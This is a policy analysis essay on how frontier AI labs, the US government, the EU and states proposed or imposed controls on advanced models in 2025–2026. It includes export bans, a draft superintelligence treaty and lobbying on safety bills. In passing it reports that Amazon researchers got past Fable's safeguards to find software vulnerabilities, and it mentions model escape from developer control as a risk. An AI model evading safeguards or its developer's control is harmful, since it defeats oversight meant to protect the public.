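### The Toda critique and a reply

Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute, a research organization in Tokyo, thinks the coalition is the wrong place to begin. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) agrees with Amodei about the size of the danger and supports his call for a government power to block models. But a pathogen designed with AI would spread to members and non-members alike. Ryan argues that managing such a risk needs verification, which requires access to the places where the danger is, and legitimacy, which requires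 giving those who must obey the rules a say in writing them. A closed group of democracies would struggle to provide either.

Ryan also notes that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits. Many of them have weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks, so they would suffer badly from an attack. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification now, the most exposed countries to have a central role in setting standards, and a body broader than any coalition to hold the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

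He raises one counterargument himself. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system for the biological weapons convention, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and withdrew from the negotiations. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing verification early. But the same history could support Amodei, since a universal negotiation let one powerful country end a decade of work.

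A better reply is that some exclusive agreements have become universal. In 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 they ran a fund to help poorer members pay for substitutes. Every member of the UN has since joined. Amodei wants a very similar arrangement, which would benefit its members, put countries that stay out at a disadvantage, and keep adding members.

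But any government could join the Montreal Protocol by controlling the chemicals it covers, whatever its political system. Amodei's coalition would require some of the governments he eventually hopes to attract to give up methods they use to stay in power. He could answer most of Ryan's criticism by dividing the coalition in two. One part would deal with catastrophic risks and be open to every country that accepted inspections and safety rules. A smaller group of democracies could keep the mutual defense and the rules on repression. China might still refuse to join the first part, but joining would no longer require it to change its political system.

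### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, goes much further than any of the labs. It believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement from the beginning.

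The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. It also bans more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model, because developers could otherwise keep improving it. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring. People could still use existing AI models.

To enforce these limits, governments would track AI chips from the factory onward. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility where inspectors could check its use. MIRI chose such a small cluster because each chip can do so much computing: 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed in the worked example of compute accounting.

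| Operations | Status in the draft | Time on 16 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring of training begins | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | Limit for further training of an existing model | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Limit for training a new model | 5 years | 7 hours |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips would need five years to reach the main limit. But if training methods became three times as efficient every year, someone starting two years later could reach the same capability with 16 chips in under seven months. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient or help developers avoid detection. It would enforce these restrictions through legal bans, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections.

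Anthropic's June framework would start regulating developers at 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would stop them. No lab has proposed an open-ended halt for every country, a ban on publishing better training methods, or inspections of clusters that a small company could afford. As a last resort, the draft allows members to use sabotage or armed force against a country that is trying to build superintelligence, even one outside the treaty, and no lab has suggested that either. The closest the labs have come is Amodei's proposal for safety thresholds and Altman and Brockman's call to limit how far AI surpasses people.

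MIRI's researchers admitted that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. The United States would have to give up the most, including its lead and its largest training runs, and the agreement would destroy much of the value of the three labs. China would give up less because it is behind, but it would also have to let foreign inspectors into its data centers, which Chinese officials have not publicly offered to do in response to any of the labs' plans.

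## What governments have done, and the limits the labs set on them

While the coalitions and treaties remained proposals, the US government held back frontier models twice in June 2026. Congress had not passed a law for this, so officials used an export rule against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to hold its model back.

### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

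Under the order, officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer releases the model to any other trusted partner. A participating lab that previews its models with selected customers would therefore show them to the government before that preview, not just before the public launch.

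The tests cover only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or AI that improves itself. Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies.

Agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On 4 August, officials reviewed a draft with several companies, and Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. If it stayed unpublished, the participating labs would know the procedure, but the public wouldn't and so couldn't check whether officials treated equally capable models alike. Hassabis, by contrast, wants to keep test questions from the labs.

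In an essay, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and asked for further measures. Two days after he published it, Anthropic lost the use of its best models.

### The export ban on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

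At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Gizmodo reported that it had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that a particular export now needs a license. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explained. It doesn't have to give notice or invite public comment before sending one.

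Lawyers disagreed about whether the government could use export controls this way. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, although the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identified two main problems. First, Lutnick had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. Second, the rules control the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

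The government's best reply is probably that access can give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. But the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if the law already covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

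The administration and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new model.

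Anthropic later tested the Amazon report's claims and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable had written code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others who have the report can repeat the test. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

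The controls lasted 18 days. Officials first let about 100 American organizations use Mythos again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). They lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

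Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic offered officials earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power to run them. Trump's order had created no power to license models, but four weeks later the Commerce Department had obtained a say in Anthropic's future releases by imposing a ban and negotiating its removal.

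The framework Anthropic had published two days before the ban probably wouldn't have let an agency act on a report of a single weakness. That would have protected Anthropic's customers if the company was right about the flaw. If Sacks was right, it might have left a dangerous model online while the agency gathered evidence, unless the danger was imminent enough for a temporary order.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of future jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards. It has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

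That criterion is sensible for a single flaw. But if a regulator used it, developers could defend each model by pointing to their rivals' models. The regulator might never find a model that adds much danger on its own, even as the whole industry became more dangerous. It would need the power to restrict all equally capable models at once.

### Government approval for GPT-5.6's first customers

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month. The request had no published legal basis. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

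OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but it hadn't expected a limit of around 20 partners, each needing government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Lutnick called Altman about the launch even after OpenAI had told senior officials its plans, The Decoder reported, citing The Information. The limited preview began on 26 June, and the public release followed in July.

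OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the model had not crossed the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI accepted the limit on the model's release as the quickest way to a wider one, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

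Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its participation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. That was legally true, but the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had gone offline. Altman's objection to officials choosing customers is strong, because early access to a powerful security model is valuable and an official could reserve it for favored companies. But the executive order already provided for officials to help choose a model's first users, as part of the scheme that OpenAI said it was helping to develop.

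### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. It commits each company to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
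- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer covers training, which Anthropic's June framework left largely to the developer's own reports. But nobody outside the company can act on a bad result. If the board ignored an auditor's warnings, the auditor could resign, but the accord gives it no regulator to complain to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signatories didn't choose a common auditor or testing method. The four commitments also don't require the audits to be published.

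The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Until Congress does so, other laws offer weak enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceiving consumers, and shareholders in a listed company can sue over misleading statements. But a promise of "robust" controls is so vague that either case would be hard to win.

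On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The order uses the term far more broadly than OpenAI did in 2023. A definition broad enough to replace "AI" would cover almost every software company if a later law used it to decide which companies had to comply.

### What the European Commission can do

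The European Union's AI Act, which carries penalties, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold. Anthropic's June framework uses the same number of operations but adds a test of revenue or spending.

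The Commission can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can ask the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

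Like Anthropic's framework, the Act doesn't require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. It also largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would struggle to stop a lab from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

| Instrument | Can officials stop a release? | Grounds | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
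| Executive Order 14409 | No | None | Decline to take part |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | Yes, by requiring a license | National security, with no published test | Negotiate or sue |
| White House accord | No | None | Leave the accord |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model | A breach, or a serious systemic risk | Reply to the Commission, then go to court |

If the Commission had received the Amazon report, it would probably have asked for documents and run tests first. That would have taken weeks or months, whereas the Commerce Department gave Anthropic less than ninety minutes. The slower procedure is safer for companies but worse for the public if a flaw is as dangerous as Sacks claimed.

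### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the government began before Fable existed. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models.

In a statement on 26 February, Amodei refused to allow two uses. One was mass domestic surveillance, because AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and the law had not caught up. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. He thought such weapons might one day be critical for defense, but said current models weren't reliable enough. He also said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk"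 and to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilization, to force it to drop its limits. He called these threats contradictory, because one treated the company as a danger and the other its model as essential.

The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal, and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military may lawfully use what it buys. The second point is serious because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei's answer depends on the law permitting some uses that a free society shouldn't accept. Normally a legislature would prohibit those uses.

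On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply-chain label, which officials had previously applied to foreign companies. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California soon blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* attributed Anthropic's rift with the government to the company's refusal.

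OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the night of 27 February. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The wording OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Critics objected that the department could change its own policy. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed, and that the company would run the models on its own cloud systems with its own safeguards. In early March OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

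Anthropic and OpenAI had named similar limits, but Anthropic wanted to write its own into the contract even where the law allowed more, while OpenAI relied mainly on existing law and its technical control of the model. Google had loosened its position a year earlier, in February 2025, when it removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, in a post that Hassabis co-signed.

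The Pentagon dispute also affected how people interpreted the June export ban. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no known plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Hegseth celebrated the ban, writing of Anthropic's expulsion from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of revenge, but he could have shown more easily that he hadn't if he had been required to treat equally capable models equally.

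### The limits Amodei would put in law

In his June essay, Amodei asked for laws on the two subjects he had failed to settle by contract. He mainly fears that AI would let a leader seize power without many people's cooperation. If soldiers refused an illegal order to fire on their fellow citizens, the leader might be able to use an army of drones instead.

He wants autonomous weapons, and any system that directs them, to be subject to courts, legislation and senior officers. A legal panel or the judiciary could hold an off switch. Developers could also train the weapons to recognize and obey legitimate authority. He accepts that democracies may need such weapons against foreign enemies, citing Ukraine's defense against Russia, but would ban their use inside the United States, including by the police.

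The off switch seems the better of the two safeguards. A weapon that judged for itself who was the legitimate authority could be mistaken or deceived, perhaps during the constitutional crisis it was supposed to help prevent. But judges could use the off switch only if they learned of an abuse in time and the military couldn't disable the switch.

On surveillance, he wants to close what he calls the data broker loophole. American agencies can buy personal data that people have shared with private companies and analyze it in bulk, often without the warrant they would need to collect it directly. AI lets agencies learn much more from the data they buy. A ban on bulk analysis would also be easier to enforce than a contract, since an agency that loses one AI supplier can turn to another.

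Amodei also distrusts companies. He cites the East India Company, which came to rule much of India, and the American corporations of the Gilded Age, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. As a check on companies, he points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic described the trust in 2023 as a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company and the power to elect a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. Since directors can dismiss a chief executive, the trust has indirect power over who runs the company.

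The trust is still a weak substitute for a regulator. Its trustees choose directors but don't approve models, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Trustees can also be close to management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, and Anthropic later hired him as its first chief global affairs officer.

### The government as owner

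A government that owned the leading AI project wouldn't need to ask for access or negotiate contracts. OpenAI's founders raised this option in 2023, but none of the three labs asks for a government project in its main policy documents from 2026. Altman came closest when he described a merger of the main labs to his staff in October, but accounts of his talk don't make clear whether governments would own the merged organization. Hassabis left his idea of a CERN for AGI out of his July framework. Amodei thinks governments can't safely have full control of AI, which is a direct argument against state ownership.

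A single public project would end the race between American labs and make it easier to slow development or protect model weights. But the government would be inspecting its own work. From 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission built the country's nuclear weapons, and it later both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and created a separate regulator, largely because critics thought it had put promotion ahead of safety. A government that owned the most capable AI would have the same conflict of interest, and much more to gain from ignoring its own inspectors.

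The government can also take a large share of control without buying anything. The Pentagon tried to dictate how a private company's model behaved by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, and in June officials helped decide when two labs could sell their models and to whom.

### Asking for a regulator without trusting the government

Anthropic wants the government to have the power to stop its models, but it also wants to be free to refuse the government as a customer. These positions are compatible as long as a law governs both. When officials did stop its models, the company complied within hours, disputed the grounds and repeated its request for a law giving the government the power to block models. This response is better evidence of the company's sincerity than an essay, though Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer a procedure with fixed grounds and a right of appeal.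 OpenAI also asked for a repeatable process after its own delay.

A statute wouldn't by itself remove the conflict of interest that made the June order suspect. In 2026 the same administration bought from the labs, fought one of them in court, and decided which models they could sell. Congress could give the power to block models to an agency that buys none and has no part in military contracts. It could also require the agency to publish its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker.

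Congress has traditionally protected regulators from the White House by giving commissioners fixed terms and limiting the president's power to dismiss them. The Supreme Court has weakened that protection in several decisions since 2020, so a new AI agency may be less independent than its founding law implies. The labs would then depend more on the courts, which would have to rule within days to help much. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between Anthropic and the administration a "fragile truce". Officials lifted the ban before any court had ruled on it, and they could impose another under the same export rules.

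## Constrain or ratify: how the labs acted when rules were proposed

After officials held back their models in June, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a proper legal procedure. Legislatures had been drafting such procedures since 2023. A company's position on a bill is better evidence of what it wants than its essays are, because the company has to accept or oppose a specific text.

### Europe and California's SB 1047

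On 16 May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and on 22 May OpenAI published its plan for an international authority. On 24 May he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation, but would leave Europe if it couldn't. He dropped the threat two days later.

*Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had already lobbied on the Act. In a paper it gave European officials in 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", the label that brought the Act's heaviest duties. Google and Microsoft had argued that those duties should fall on a company that puts a general model to a risky use, such as screening job applicants, rather than on the model's developer.

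The AI Act was the main binding law under consideration, and OpenAI worked to keep its own products out of the strictest category. It could defend this as consistent with what it had told the Senate and the public, that only future, stronger models needed a license. In 2025 all three labs signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the Act, but Meta refused to sign.

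California's SB 1047 came closer to what Altman had asked for. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

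OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Google opposed it too. Anthropic asked for amendments, mainly to drop a proposed state agency and to stop California from penalizing a developer before any harm had occurred. The bill's sponsor accepted many of these changes, and the final text let the state seek penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

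Anthropic therefore weakened a government's power to act in advance, and 22 months later Amodei asked Congress for that kind of power. His explanation for weakening the earlier power was that nobody yet knew what to test for. That is a good reason to avoid detailed requirements, but a weaker one for making officials wait for an imminent threat before they penalize a developer that ignores its own safety protocol.

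### Lighter requests in 2025

In early 2025 the new Trump administration invited proposals for an AI plan. OpenAI suggested relief from state laws for labs that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Google also asked for federal rules that would override state rules. Anthropic asked the government to build its capacity to test models for national security risks and to tighten export controls. It did not ask for the government to have the power to block a model.

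On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had asked a different Senate committee to require developers to get a license before proceeding.

Republicans in Congress were meanwhile trying to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei publicly opposed the plan that June, when many other technology leaders supported it or kept quiet. The Senate removed it 99 to 1 in July, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a second attempt, through a defense bill, also failed.

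### The state transparency laws

California's next bill, SB 53, required much less than SB 1047. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the state can't block a model. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and had written to Newsom in August asking that California treat labs as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government.

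OpenAI's dealings with the bill's supporters also drew criticism. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said the subpoena concerned its lawsuit with Elon Musk and who was funding its critics.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to weaken it by dropping the ban and bringing it closer to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result.

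In his June 2026 essay, Amodei listed RAISE, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that Anthropic had helped pass. All three concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic already published much of this material, so the laws mainly ratified its existing practice. They still prevent it from quietly ending that practice, and they bind competitors that publish less.

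### Money in elections

Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its other founding backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group supports candidates who want light national rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump.

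OpenAI says Brockman's donations are personal, but they are still relevant to what OpenAI wants because he is its president and signed its November statement on keeping people in control of AI.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and opposes overriding state AI laws unless a strong federal law replaces them. Google and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in 2025. Such donations are common among large companies and are weak evidence of the donors' views on AI policy.

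Anthropic's donation is evidence that it wants some regulation, since the money went to oppose a well-funded group that much of its industry supports. But Anthropic didn't have to say which safeguards it would accept in order to donate to a broad campaign for them.

### Anthropic's October draft

Anthropic answered that question in October with its own bill. It was circulating the draft privately in Congress when Politico obtained a copy, and a spokesperson confirmed it on 16 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Much of the bill follows the June framework, including requirements that developers test their models, publish safety plans and submit to independent evaluation.

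The government's power to block a model is narrower than in the June framework. It could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework, isn't on that list.

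Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Labs could pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. In June Anthropic had suggested a common industry fund and random assignment to protect against lenient evaluators.

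Had the draft bill been law in June, it would have changed what happened to Anthropic more than anything the company had decided. The Commerce Department would have needed a judge's approval and evidence of imminent mass harm, rather than just a letter. After the June freeze, Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, and the June framework had offered court approval as one option. But the bill combines nearly every available limit on the regulator.

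Charlie Bullock of LawAI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Six weeks later he said that under the draft, nobody could constrain the labs as they raced toward self-improving AI. In a post that Common Dreams reproduced, he said that Anthropic's explanation, as he understood it, was that the draft was a mistake, and that he didn't believe this explanation.

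The FRONTIER Act may share one weakness of Anthropic's draft, a high threshold for government action. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent testing organizations, welcomed the House bill but asked its sponsors to let the government act earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Anthropic's draft went further than the bill by adding a judge and excluding other agencies.

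### Who may overrule the states

Anthropic's October draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, including parts of laws the company had helped to pass. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong federal law.

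In practice, a federal law can be either a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Suppose Congress gives a lab 15 days to report an incident and New York gives it 72 hours. If the federal law is a floor, the lab must also meet New York's deadline. If it is a ceiling, only the federal deadline applies, and no state can shorten it if 15 days turns out to be too long.

According to thezvi, Amodei wrote in November that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He didn't say which areas would be exceptions. If Anthropic holds to this position, it will have to rewrite its own draft.

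OpenAI still emphasizes a single national standard, and its June framework covered pre-emption in far more detail than the tests themselves. Google made a similar request in 2025. The chief executive of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, said in December that the association wants a "harmonized national approach". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reported his warning that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses most.

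In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state laws, because differing state laws are costly and confusing. That argument applies more strongly to rules on chatbots or deepfakes, which affect thousands of companies, than to rules on frontier safety. Only a handful of very rich companies have to follow the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and those laws are broadly alike.

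Congress has mostly treated pre-emption of state laws as a condition of passing a federal safety law. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, that draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. In return, large developers would have faced audits by licensed auditors every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

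Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reported that two software industry groups supported the draft, while unions and consumer groups opposed its pre-emption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft couldn't be the basis for productive dialogue. In September a Senate draft offered a similar bargain. It would give Washington the power to block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

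Regulating development separately from use makes sense for most technologies, but in the final stage of AI development the greatest danger may arise inside the lab, and the House draft would take the regulation of development away from the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who has proposed a frontier safety bill, called three years "a lifetime in AI", and it is longer than Amodei expects Powerful AI to take.

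Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, because they cross state lines, and child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. The blogger thezvi could accept national rules on deepfakes and child safety, but wants states to keep their power over frontier models in case Congress does too little. Fiefia's division makes more sense if Congress passes a strong law and keeps it up to date, but Congress's record so far is a reason to prefer thezvi's.

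### Who pays for the harm

States also decide most questions of liability, which determines whether someone harmed by an AI model can sue its developer. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would be protected if it hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill.

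Google told the White House in 2025 that developers often can't see how customers use their models and shouldn't be responsible for misuse. This is fair when a customer removes safeguards or deceives the developer, but it would also excuse a developer that released a model with safeguards it knew were weak.

Amodei's November position is that a developer should pay when it fails to take reasonable care, with liability divided according to fault. InfoCom noted that companies would remain liable even if they had met the new safety rules. This position would rule out the original version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. It would be easier to reconcile with AB 1405, a companion proposal to register AI auditors and set standards for their conduct.

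A shield gives companies a reason to seek certification, which is its main attraction. It also makes the certificate far more valuable to a developer, which increases the pressure on the certifier to grant it.

Liability wouldn't be enough without regulation. According to Hot Air, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public. If one of its models caused $5 trillion of damage, the company's entire value would cover less than a third of it. A developer therefore has too little financial reason to avoid the worst outcomes, and a lawsuit can only come after the harm. Amodei also rejects the idea that liability alone could keep AI safe.

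Some Democrats want to go further than he does. In October a House member proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Five questions for each proposal

The table applies the same five questions to each of the labs' main proposals. The fourth question is the most direct test of whether a rule constrains a lab, and the fifth shows whether the lab has tried to turn the proposal into law.

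| Proposal | Who writes the standard? | Can the state refuse before the lab acts? | Does it reach training and internal use? | Would it have changed a decision the lab has made? | Has the lab backed a bill that contains it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's international authority, May 2023 | States, after companies try out the rules | Perhaps, by restricting deployment | Yes | Not in 2023, when no model met the threshold | No |
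| Altman's license, May 2023 | A new agency | Yes | Yes | Probably, once models reached the licensed scale | No, and he opposed pre-approval in 2025 |
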